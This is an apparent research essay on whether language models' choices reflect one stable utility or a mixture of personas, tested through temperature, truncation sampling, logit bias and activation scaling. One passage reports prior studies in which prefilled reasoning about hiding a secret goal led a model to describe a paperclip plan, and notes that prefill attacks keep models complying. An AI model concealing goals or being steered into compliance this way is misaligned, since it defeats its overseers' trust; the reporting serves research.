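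For one-token answers, Buchanan and Foster are right that varying the temperature adds nothing to the estimate of β, even if several personas contributed to the logits. If two options have equal logits, they are equally likely at every temperature, so the point of indifference can't move from the majority's β to the average β, as it can when the model samples a persona before answering. They suggest re-estimating β at other temperatures to confirm that it stays the same. A model made of averaged personas would pass this check as easily as a model with one preference, as long as the utility formula fitted its logits well. If β did change, the most likely cause would be a poor fit of the formula. At low temperatures most choices become nearly certain, so the estimate depends mainly on the few menus close to indifference, where the formula may fit differently.

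### Does the exact match show that the logits are utilities?

An exact softmax representation is weak evidence that a model has preferences, because any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms. The proof therefore covers a choice between "the" and "a" in the middle of a sentence as well as a choice between investments. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists three independent origins for the formula: Luce's choice rule, McFadden's random-utility derivation and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics. The Boltzmann distribution describes how physical systems spread over energy states, so the formula also applies to systems without preferences.

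*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) shows how easily the question can be overlooked. The paper estimates how much a model would pay for features such as a view, and rejects the mixed logit, which allows preferences to vary, on the grounds that variation in one model's answers is sampling noise. The premise is reasonable, since sampling noise explains why the answers differ from run to run, but the probabilities being sampled could still be an average over conflicting preferences.

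Besides relying on the formula, Buchanan and Foster test consistency by comparing prompts, since the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Their six indices run from 0 to 1.

| Index | What a score of 1 means | Lowest of 12 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the offered labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical investments get equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
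| Monotonicity | The dominant investment always gets the higher probability | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Preferences over three investments never form a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradually improving an investment takes it through a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence | Adding a dominated third investment leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

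The failures are large. Gemma 4 31B's independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 94–6. On reflexivity, most of the models strongly favour one position when the two investments are identical. Buchanan and Foster play this down, because a model that picks between identical investments loses nothing. But in their breakdown for the seven open-weight models, position also decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42% when the estimated utilities were equal. It decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one investment dominated the other. Letting four of the models reason in writing first increased the estimated position bias in all four.

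Rewording the question also changed some of the estimates. Llama 3.1 8B's β was 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 with a compact table, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The Llama result is hard to describe as one fixed utility. Under random preference, each wording could bring out a different persona. Under random utility, the wording could change how the model values the options. Neither explanation involves drawing a new preference on each run.

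The high transitivity scores are weak evidence for a single preference. Suppose the model mixes cautious and bold investor personas that differ only in β, and each always follows its own ranking. The majority choice on every pair of investments then matches that of the persona with the median β, so the majority choices never form a cycle and the mixture gets a perfect transitivity score.

The size of the logit gaps is better evidence. On menus that traded return against risk, the open-weight models' log-odds averaged 4.2 in absolute value after correcting for position, or a split of about 98.5 to 1.5. If a model averaged over personas with strong and opposite preferences, weighted 70–30, its log-odds would stay near 0.85 however strong those preferences became. So on a typical menu, either the personas mostly agreed or one of them had nearly all the weight. But the gaps vary widely between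 models, with κ almost forty times as large for Gemma 4 as for Llama 3.1 8B, and models with small gaps could still be more even mixtures.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to match utilities they had chosen. On menus the model had not seen in training, they recovered a β of 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. This is good evidence that the estimator can find a single utility when there is one. It doesn't show that the untrained model had one, and neither could a temperature sweep, because the trained and untrained models obey the same identity.

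### What a one-token sweep can still check

The experimenter knows in advance how the curve should look, so a one-token sweep is a good way to check whether the temperature setting works, which it may not. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support temperature. A direct request that includes it returns an error, but the same request sent through the gateway OpenRouter succeeds, and the model samples at its default temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) as settings that have no effect on the model.

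If the temperature setting has no effect, the curve is flat, as it would be under pure random preference. A one-token question can reveal this fault when one answer has a share of 0.70 at T = 1, because a working setting must raise that share to 0.845 at T = 0.5. With 400 runs at each temperature, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about 3 points.

The sweep can also show whether the provider samples from the full distribution. If it does, a plot of the log-odds against 1/T is a straight line through zero. Truncation can break the line by removing one of the answers, which is why Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1. Other changes are harder to detect. A sweep of choice shares would miss a provider that multiplied every temperature by 1.2, since the line would still be straight and pass through zero. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting whether a provider has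 substituted a different model, allows that an honest provider may rescale the temperature or add a default system prompt. It fits an effective temperature between 0.30 and 1.80, choosing the value at which the responses look as typical as expected.

Finally, a temperature sweep measures how much probability goes to tokens outside the offered options. Suppose A leads B by 0.85 logits and 100,000 other tokens each sit 20 logits below A. Together, those other tokens receive about 0.01% of the probability at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The effect is smaller in real models. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that valid immediate replies from Gemma 4 in a two-player game fell from 100% at T = 1 to 87% at T = 2. The share going to invalid tokens can be large even at T = 1, where Llama 3.1 70B gave 24% of its probability to tokens outside the menu of investments. Discarding invalid one-token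 answers leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, but it reduces the sample most at high temperatures, where the shares of A and B are already close.

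## What changes when the model writes or reasons before it answers?

A model that writes before it answers can draw a preference at random, as random-preference accounts require. Each word it samples becomes part of the prefix for the next, so two runs with the same prompt can reach the answer token with different logits. One run may open with "The main thing is to avoid a loss" and another with "The upside here is hard to ignore". If the first opening nearly always leads to A and the second to B, the model has in effect drawn its preference by sampling the opening.

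The reply then has two stages. First the model samples some text h, and then it samples the answer token, with a gap of g(h) logits between A and B that depends on h. At temperature T, the share for A is

P(A) = Σ q_T(h) × S(g(h)/T)

where the sum runs over every text the model could write before answering, q_T(h) is the probability of writing h at that temperature, and S turns log-odds into a probability. The formula resembles the combined model of preference noise and response noise, with texts in place of preferences. But the weights now depend on temperature, whereas we assumed earlier that mixture weights do not.

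### How an opening selects a persona

The earlier tables used two personas, one with a weight of 70% that prefers A by 4 logits and one with a weight of 30% that prefers B by 4 logits. Suppose the first is cautious and begins 20% of its replies with "Safety comes first", while the second is a gambler and begins 1% of its replies that way. Once the model has written those words, Bayes' rule raises the cautious persona's weight from 0.70 to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.003), or 0.979, and the probability of A rises from 0.693 to 0.962. If the model instead begins with "I would choose", which both personas write equally often, the weights don't change, and the answer token is still drawn from the 70–30 average of the two personas, as in a one-token reply.

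Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply this idea to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They write the distribution of a speaker's next utterance u, given the conversation c, as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z is the speaker's hidden state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. One way to produce an utterance from this distribution is to draw a speaker first and then let that speaker talk. The network doesn't have to work that way, because it can average over speakers at every token and get the same distribution. In that case the speaker is only as definite as the text so far makes it. Kang and colleagues draw a practical conclusion along these lines. If a prompt lists a few traits of a person, two runs may add further traits that contradict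 each other, and they count this as two different people who both fit the prompt, not as a mistake. To keep the person the same for the next question, the experimenter has to add the new traits to the prompt.

The evidence comes from seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and five collections of dialogue. The base models assigned human utterances about the same probability per token as their own samples, while the instruction-tuned models assigned their own samples much higher probability than human utterances. This fits the idea that base models cover a broad population of speakers and that instruction tuning narrows it. It is weaker evidence for personas with stable preferences, since any accurate predictor of human text would assign similar probabilities to human utterances and its own samples.

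Whether a mixture survives instruction tuning matters more here, because most choice experiments use assistants. Kang and colleagues argue that this training makes the model's personality largely independent of the conversation, so that it no longer behaves as a simple mixture. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a refined character, "the Assistant", which the model plays in its own turns. It also says that training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and that randomness at runtime still affects which version appears in a given reply. These versions are probably more similar to one another than the characters a base model would produce.

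Some of the support comes from experiments in which someone other than the model writes the start of its output. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model went on to describe a plan to make paperclips. They doubt that its training would have encouraged this goal, which is a stock motive of fictional AI villains. They also point to attacks that make a model begin its reply by complying, after which it tends to keep complying.

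Describing a person in the prompt also measurably shifts a model's answers. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of the described person at a time, such as their tolerance for risk, and measured how far the log-odds between two answers moved. Across seven pairs of open models, the average shift after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the shift in the base model, so instruction tuning doesn't make answers insensitive to personas. In all these cases, though, the experimenter supplied the persona. The results show that a persona in the prefix can steer the answer, but not how often a model will adopt different personas on its own.

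Even when the prompt assigns a persona, much of the text still depends on chance. As a rough measure of this, *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared three self-introductions written for each persona on features such as length, hedging and emotional words. On average, differences between personas accounted for about a third of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B and half in Qwen3-4B, and sampling accounted for the rest. These are features of style, which may vary a good deal while preferences stay the same. Personas can also fade over a long dialogue. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that the assigned character's word patterns become rarer and those of the model's default voice return. This is a bigger problem for an experiment that asks many questions in one conversation than for one that starts a new conversation for each question.

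One of Marks and colleagues' results is easier to explain with a single stable preference. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model prefers and a harmful one it avoids. In one version, heads led to the preferred task, and the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the trained model favoured the preferred outcome, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. Since the model was continuing the user's words, the preference doesn't seem to belong only to the character it adopts in its own turn.

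### Temperature changes the mixture weights

Most interfaces apply one temperature to the whole reply, so it affects which persona the model samples as well as which answer it gives. Suppose the first token determines both, with a 70% chance at T = 1 of an opening that leads to A and a 30% chance of one that leads to B. The model then chooses A 84.5% of the time at T = 0.5 and 60.4% of the time at T = 2, exactly as under random utility, even though it follows a single preference without error within each run.

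Some noise at the answer stage makes little difference. The next table again uses personas with gaps of 4 logits, on the assumption that the first token fully reveals which persona is writing. The random-utility column uses a single gap of 0.81 logits, which gives the same share at T = 1 as the personas do.

| Temperature | Temperature applied to the answer only | Temperature applied to the whole reply | Random utility |
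|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.836 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.579 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.592 | 0.524 | 0.551 |

The plateau at low temperatures, which was the best evidence for a mixture when the persona came first, disappears. The curve is instead slightly steeper, because raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the openings and the answers at the same time. The largest difference from random utility is less than 3 points, at T = 4, where the model may well be writing nonsense. It would take about 1,400 runs for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

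A written argument can produce almost the same temperature curve as random utility without any personas. Suppose a model writes three independent points, each of which favours A with probability 0.6 at T = 1, and then answers with the majority. A wins 64.8% of the time. At T = 0.5 each point favours A with probability 0.692 and A wins 77.4% of the time, while random utility starting from 64.8% predicts 77.2%. At T = 2 both give 57.6%. The answer follows from the reasoning in every run, but the model has no stable preference, only a slight tendency for each point to favour A. This seems to me at least as plausible a picture of a reasoning model as one in which a fixed persona sets the preference from the first word.

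### One opening against three

A mixture of personas can still produce a distinctive pattern across temperatures if some personas have more possible openings than others. Suppose persona A has one opening, with probability 0.4, and persona B has three, with probability 0.2 each. Each opening starts with a different token and always leads to that persona's answer. At T = 1, A's share is 0.40. At T = 0.5, we square the four probabilities, which gives 0.16 for A and a total of 0.12 for B, so A's share is 0.57. At T = 2, A's share is 0.32, and near zero it is 1, because A has the most likely opening.

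A's share crosses one half at a temperature of about 0.63. Even when the model writes first, a single fixed utility can't produce this crossing. If every text left the same gap g between the options, the share would be S(g/T) whatever the weights of the texts, which never crosses one half as the temperature T changes. So a crossing shows that what the model writes first affects what it chooses.

However, the mark depends on where the openings branch. Suppose B's three openings share a first token, such as "I", and split only at the second. The four complete openings have the same probabilities as before, but at the first token A now has probability 0.4 and B has 0.6.

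| Temperature | A's share if all four first tokens differ | A's share if B's openings share a first token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.308 |
| 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.165 |

In the right-hand column, B's lead only grows as the temperature falls, and the numbers again match random utility exactly. The personas, their preferences and their weights at T = 1 are the same in both columns. So whether a mixture's choice probability crosses one half as the temperature falls can depend on whether two sentences begin with the same word.

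Sharpening the distribution over whole replies would remove this dependence. It uses only the probabilities of the complete replies, which are the same in both columns, so it gives the left-hand figures in both cases. Karan and Du showed that this sharpening differs from sampling each token at a low temperature.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that applying temperature to each token differs from applying it to the whole reply by a factor, at each position, for the likelihood of future completions. It also proves that the two methods agree on the last token, because nothing follows it, so the distinction doesn't arise for a one-token answer. The difference matters once the model writes a paragraph first, and an ordinary temperature setting doesn't offer the whole-reply method. Karan and Du approximate that method by repeatedly rewriting parts of a reply and accepting or rejecting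 the changes. The sampler in *Sharpen Without Search* extends 16 candidate replies in parallel and discards the less likely ones.

A crossing also doesn't show that the different openings belong to different personas. The model may simply have more ways of introducing B than of introducing A, much as a one-token label can have several spellings. Before interpreting the openings as preferences, we would want them to predict choices on other questions too. If a cautious opening also predicts the safer option in an unrelated gamble later in the same text, a persona becomes a reasonable explanation. If it predicts only the answer it introduces, the model may just be phrasing its choice differently.

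### How much does the text settle before the answer?

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, ran an experiment that lets us separate the two stages. They asked GPT-4o whether it would buy Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither, and collected 1,000 answers at each of 16 Pampers prices between 25 and 40 cents per nappy. Huggies always cost 30 cents each. In each reply, they found the first token that settled the choice and recorded the probability the model gave each option at that point. They call these probabilities "model belief", to distinguish them from the option the model then sampled.

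At a Pampers price of 31 cents, Sun and Zhang also varied the temperature from 0 to 1.8, with 1,000 runs at each setting. The probabilities they recorded are T = 1 values at every setting, though they follow text that the model sampled at the temperature being tested. Sun and Zhang describe temperature as affecting which tokens the model samples without altering the underlying probabilities, and their results agree. Probabilities scaled to a temperature near zero would have been almost exactly 0 or 1, but the average belief stayed close to the Pampers share at T = 1.

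If we leave "neither" aside, average belief corresponds to Σ q_T(h) × S(g(h)) and the choice share to Σ q_T(h) × S(g(h)/T). Temperature can change average belief only through the text before the answer, so the difference between the two shows how temperature affects the answer itself. Comparing them is an easier substitute for setting a separate temperature for each stage.

Below T = 1, the model chose Pampers, the more popular brand, more often than at T = 1, while average belief barely moved, so almost all the effect of cooling came from the answer stage. Above T = 1, both the choice share and average belief became more even, the choice share more so, so the hotter text had begun to change the answer's probabilities as well. Above T = 1.8, the replies stopped making sense. Belief varied between runs even at T = 0, which complicates the interpretation. Sun and Zhang tentatively attribute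 this variation to how OpenAI's interface works.

The spread of belief across runs is even more informative than its average. Sun and Zhang prove that the variance of choices equals the variance of belief plus the average of b(1 − b), where b is the belief in one run. If the text before the answer had committed the model to one brand, b would have been close to 0 or 1 in each run, and the two variances would have been nearly equal. In our 70–30 mixture with gaps of 4 logits, a fully revealing opening would account for 92% of the variance in choices. Averaged over the 16 prices at T = 1, the variance was 0.0046 for belief and 0.1109 for choices, so the text accounted for about 4% of the variation in choices and the draw of the brand token for the other 96%.

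This is fairly strong evidence that, at least in this task, the model doesn't settle on a persona or argument before it names a brand. But it had little opportunity to do so, because the settling token came sixth on average, after phrases like "I would choose" that hardly distinguish one kind of shopper from another. Of two common openings, "I would choose" was followed by Pampers in 58% of replies and "I would choose to buy" in 89%. These counts pool all 16 prices, though, so the second opening may be more common when Pampers are cheap. The small variance of belief at a given price suggests that much of the difference does come from price.

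### When the model reasons at length

Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to commit to an answer. If the reasoning ends with a clear verdict, the logit gap between the options at the answer token becomes so large that moderate temperatures have almost no effect there, and any variation must come from the reasoning. Foster found that reasoning makes choices more deterministic. This could happen because the reasoning in each run settles the choice more firmly, or because the reasoning in different runs keeps favoring the same option. Under random preference, only the first explanation should hold, and the model's choice should still vary from run to run.

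Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the second possibility in *GYROval*. In each of their 224 scenarios, a model chooses between two legitimate courses of action that reflect opposite values, such as obedience and personal autonomy. They tested five models with and without reasoning, and each model made the same choice both ways on 90% to 97% of the scenarios. Part of this agreement may reflect a preference for the option in the first or second position, since they kept the order of the options fixed.

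The direct answers varied very little. At a temperature of 0, the median model repeated its choice in about 99.5% of runs. Eleven models also answered at the temperature their developers recommend, and none showed a statistically significant change in its overall scores. We would expect this if most logit gaps are large, in which case neither account has much variation to explain. Average scores can also stay the same when changes on individual items cancel out.

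Didenko and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the final choice from a numerical summary of the reasoning text. It was right 85.4% of the time, or 81.2% when both choices count equally, where guessing would give 50%. The reasoning clearly contains information about the answer, but a classifier can do well by recognising the scenario and learning which option models usually pick there, even if the reasoning has no influence on the choice. To support random preference, a study would have to show that differences in reasoning between runs of the same model on the same scenario predict differences in choice. Didenko and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning causes the choice, and allow that it may be a justification after the fact.

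A model's answer also doesn't always follow from the reasoning before it. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the sum was correct, but it began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, then corrected itself. They suspect that the model has a strong habit of answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. A choice experiment that recorded only the first word of the reply would count this run as a "no", and the disagreement between the reasoning and the answer would look like response noise, even though lowering the temperature would not weaken such a strong habit.

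## What do top-p, top-k and changes to the logits add?

Top-p and top-k rule out some answers, whereas temperature only makes unlikely answers rarer or more common. An experimenter can also change the logits directly, by rescaling all of them or by adding a constant to one. These changes can distinguish the two accounts if they affect only the answer stage and the model's persona is already fixed by then.

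This example compares two choosers at T = 1. The single chooser has one utility gap of 0.85 logits and picks A 70% of the time. The mixture has the two personas from the earlier tables. The one with 70% weight prefers A by 4 logits, and the one with 30% weight prefers B by 4 logits.

### Deleting the less likely answer

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because models spread a little probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, which together are sampled often enough to derail a text. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least p, removes the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

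At top-p 0.9, the single chooser's 0.70 probability for A is below the threshold, so B stays in the set and the shares don't change. At top-p 0.6, A meets the threshold on its own, so B is removed and the model picks A every time. Between these two settings, A's share changes only at top-p 0.70, where it jumps from 0.70 to 1.

In the mixture, each persona gives its favourite a probability of 0.982. Top-p 0.95 therefore removes the other option for both personas, and A's share rises from 0.693 to exactly 0.70. Lowering p further doesn't change the mixture's share. At top-p 0.6, the single chooser should always pick A, while the mixture should pick A 70% of the time, so one B answer rules out the single chooser. If the mixture is right, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one B.

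When personas differ in confidence, a sweep of p produces several jumps. In the earlier example, 60% of draws favoured A by 1 logit and 40% favoured B by 4, so the first persona gives A a probability of 0.731 and the second gives B 0.982. A's share is 0.446 without truncation, 0.439 for p between 0.731 and 0.982, and 0.600 for p below 0.731. The majority switches from B to A, as it does when the temperature falls, but here the value of p at the switch also shows how confident the first persona was. A single chooser produces only one jump, always towards its favourite.

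Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens. It is more useful with three options than with two, where k = 1 is the same as a temperature of zero and k = 2 does nothing. If a single chooser picks A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, setting k = 2 removes C and raises A to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. If the model instead draws a persona for each choice, and 50%, 30% and 20% of draws strongly favour A, B and C respectively, k = 2 removes only each persona's least likely option, so C's share stays close to 20%.

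Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat*. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, and they suggest a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1, min-p removes an answer that trails the other by more than 2.3 logits, so both personas in the mixture lose their less likely answer. The single chooser is unaffected, because removing B would take a fraction above 0.43.

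Top-p can produce a false result because it counts the whole vocabulary, whereas min-p compares B directly with A. If a single chooser gave 24% of its probability to tokens outside the menu, as Llama 3.1 70B did for Buchanan and Foster, and split the rest 70–30 between A and B, A would have a probability of 0.532 and B 0.228. Top-p 0.6 would then keep both, as long as B was the second most likely token, and the chooser would look like a mixture even though its 70–30 split had not changed. Top-k 1 avoids this problem, but it can pick the less likely option every time if the probability of the more likely one is divided between several spellings.

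Truncation also undermines the test with dominated options. At T = 1, top-p 0.95 removes an option that trails by 3 logits, because the better option's probability of 0.953 already exceeds the cutoff. An experimenter who left top-p at 0.95 would never see the model choose the dominated option and might conclude that the model has no response noise.

### When truncation reaches the earlier text

Interfaces normally apply truncation to every token, so it can remove a persona before the model reaches the answer. If the first token reveals which of two personas will answer, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, top-p 0.6 removes the second persona's opening. The mixture then picks A every time, just like the single chooser. Milder settings remove only rare personas. With three openings at 80%, 15% and 5%, top-p 0.9 removes the third and raises the first to 84%.

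Truncation can remove a persona that has substantial weight if that weight is spread over many opening tokens. Suppose the persona that prefers B still has a weight of 30% but spreads it over 30 openings of 1% each, while the persona that prefers A always uses the same opening. Top-p 0.9 keeps 20 of the 30, which raises A's share from 70% to 78%. Min-p 0.05 deletes all 30, because each is below the cutoff of 3.5% (5% of the top token's 70%), so A's share rises to 100%. Top-k 40 deletes none and leaves A's share at 70%. The three rules give different choice shares even though the personas and their preferences are the same.

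Truncation can be local, rescaling the probabilities of the surviving tokens at every step, or global, rescaling the probabilities of the surviving texts once at the end. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studies how local rescaling distorts the distribution over whole texts. Suppose two openings are equally likely, and truncation later removes a fifth of the probability of what could follow the second. Local rescaling leaves the openings at 50–50, while global rescaling gives 56–44. Ordinary truncation is local, so a persona loses probability at the point where its opening diverges from the others, and unlikely wording later on doesn't reduce that probability further.

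There is some evidence that top-p and a lower temperature make rarer branches less common in generated text. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) uses prompts with two grammatical readings. In its title, for example, "the prompt" could be what the model understood, until "was" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. Top-p 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9 each shifted the completions further towards the reading the model already preferred, by the same amount on average. The paper tested readings of a sentence, not personas, but a persona that depends on a less likely continuation should become rarer in the same way.

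### Why the order matters

Temperature changes the probabilities that top-p uses, so the result depends on which of the two is applied first. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that the popular packages Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. The table shows A's share when top-p 0.95 is applied only to the answer.

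| Temperature | Single chooser, temperature first | Single chooser, top-p first | Mixture, temperature first | Mixture, top-p first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

If top-p is applied before temperature, it removes each persona's less likely answer based on the probabilities at T = 1, and raising the temperature can't restore it. The mixture then has the same flat curve as pure random preference, even though its personas have response noise. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists llama.cpp's defaults as top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. An experimenter who changes only the temperature in llama.cpp could easily get this flat curve by accident.

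If temperature is applied before truncation, lowering it makes the truncation stricter. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) calculates that at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9, a token becomes certain if its probability at T = 1 is at least 0.823. Top-p keeps only that token once its odds after cooling reach 9 to 1, which requires odds of only 9 to the power 0.7, or about 4.7 to 1, before cooling. Lower temperature can also remove a fairly likely token. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), a Chinese word has a probability of more than 16% in the middle of an English sentence at top-p 0.75, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 removes it altogether.

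Published checks can have the same problem. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models choose between bookings, retested five models that always seemed to pick the same position on the list. At T = 0.7, with top-p 0.95 and top-k 40, four of the five still did so. If temperature was applied before top-p, any option with a probability above 0.887 at T = 1 would have become certain. The check can show that these models strongly favour one position, but not whether they would occasionally choose the other.

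Raising the temperature before truncation enlarges the set of tokens kept. Roush and colleagues found that going from T = 1 to T = 2 raised the median number of tokens kept per step from 2 to about 90,000 with top-p 0.9, and from 1 to 14 with min-p 0.1. When they chose the set at T = 1 and applied temperature afterwards, min-p preserved text quality up to T = 3. This order could help an experimenter who wants readable reasoning at a high temperature, but the rare openings that min-p deletes would be unreachable at every temperature. It may not be possible to tell from accuracy tests which order a system uses, since La Rosa found that reversing it changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the models in the main comparison at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

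### Multiplying logits and activations

Multiplying all the final logits by a constant c is the same as dividing the temperature by c. The only practical advantage is that a researcher who runs the model locally can rescale the logits at the answer token alone.

The multiplication has to come after every other step, including any cap on the logits. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a model that passes its final logits through the function 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps them between −30 and 30. Raw logits of 20 and 16 end up 2.85 apart. Doubling them to 40 and 32 reduces this gap to 2.46, because both values are now close to the cap. Halving the temperature instead would double the gap to 5.69. The cap's effect is large enough to matter in experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies interventions on models' internal states, reports that a simple geometric prediction of their largest effect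 was off by a median of 28% for Gemma 2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% for models without a cap.

Scaling activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers, is less like changing the temperature. Most models normalise the last hidden state before computing the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, which subtracts the mean of the hidden state and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the whole hidden state also doubles its mean and standard deviation, so the logits barely change. Doubling only part of it changes the relative sizes of its parts, which can change the ranking of the answers.

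In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained multipliers for activations inside GPT-2 models to switch the favoured answer between two tokens, such as "Berlin" and "Paris" after a prompt that wrongly calls Paris the capital of Germany. Unlike a reversal caused by temperature, a reversal at the answer stage caused by scaling activations is therefore not evidence of a mixture.

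The effect doesn't have to grow steadily either. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "joy" to the hidden state at increasing strengths. In eleven language models, the probabilities of most related tokens rose and then fell. They also proved that at extreme strengths the normalisation makes the logits independent of the prompt, so the options in the prompt no longer affect the model's output.

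One internal mechanism resembles temperature. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which enlarge the hidden state in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. Normalisation then divides the hidden state by a larger number, which shrinks the gaps between logits but hardly changes their ranking. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions share many of these neurons. Response noise may therefore vary between prefixes even when the experimenter holds T constant.

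### Adding a constant to one option

Many interfaces offer a setting called logit bias. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines it as adding a chosen number to each token's logit before the softmax. In the random-utility representation, a bias of 2 towards B adds 2 to B's utility. Logit bias seems to me the most informative of these changes, because it shows how large the utility gaps are as well as which option each persona prefers.

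A bias of 2 towards B changes the single chooser's gap from 0.85 in favour of A to 1.15 in favour of B, and A's share falls from 0.70 to 0.24. In the mixture, the persona that prefers A still does so by 2 logits and picks it 88% of the time. The other persona already picked B almost every time, so the bias barely changes its answers. A's share is therefore 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.002, or 0.62. Even with only 20 runs, the difference between 0.24 and 0.62 is more than three times the standard error of a share.

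| Bias towards B | A's share, single chooser | A's share, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.992 | 0.850 |
| −2 | 0.945 | 0.734 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.350 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.083 |

The single chooser's share has one steep fall, centred on its gap. The mixture's share falls around −4 and again around 4, where the bias cancels each persona's gap. For a very small bias, the rate at which A's log-odds fall is

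Σ w(k) × p(k) × (1 − p(k)) / [P × (1 − P)]

where p(k) is persona k's probability of choosing A and P is the overall share. This ratio is the fraction of the variation in choices that arises at the answer stage. It equals 1 for a single chooser and 0.08 for the mixture. In Sun and Zhang's nappy experiment, where 96% of the variation arose at the answer stage, it would be about 0.96, and a bias would have worked almost exactly as random utility predicts.

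The contrast is weaker if the personas have mild preferences. With gaps of 1 logit, a bias of 2 lowers the mixture's share of A choices from 59% to 20%, and lowers a single chooser's from 59% to 16%. Lowering the temperature strengthens the contrast, as long as the software adds the bias before dividing by T. At T = 0.5 and a bias of 2, the original single chooser picks A 9% of the time, and the mixture with 4-logit gaps picks it 69% of the time.

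At a temperature of zero, the smallest bias that reverses the answer measures the gap between the two options' logits in that run. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) recovers probabilities that an interface hides by searching for the smallest bias that makes a given token the top choice. An experimenter could save the text before the answer in each run and repeat this search from that text. The single chooser would need a bias of 0.85 towards B to reverse its answer in every run, while the mixture would need 4 towards B in 70% of runs and 4 towards A in the rest.

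A large negative bias can also remove an option without changing the prompt. This avoids one difficulty with the near-copy test, in which adding A′ to the prompt could change the other logits. The experimenter can keep A, A′ and B in the prompt throughout and block A′ only at the answer stage. Blocking A′ raises B's share from 0.176 to 0.30 for the single chooser, but only from 0.296 to 0.307 for the mixture.

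None of these tests works unless the model has settled on a persona before it answers. The one-token identity applies to bias as well as temperature, since adding 2 to B's logit multiplies the odds of A by 0.135, however the network arrived at those odds. If the model has averaged the two personas into a share of 0.693 for A, the bias lowers that share to 0.234, almost the same as for the single chooser. Top-p 0.6 would produce A every time, as it would for the single chooser.

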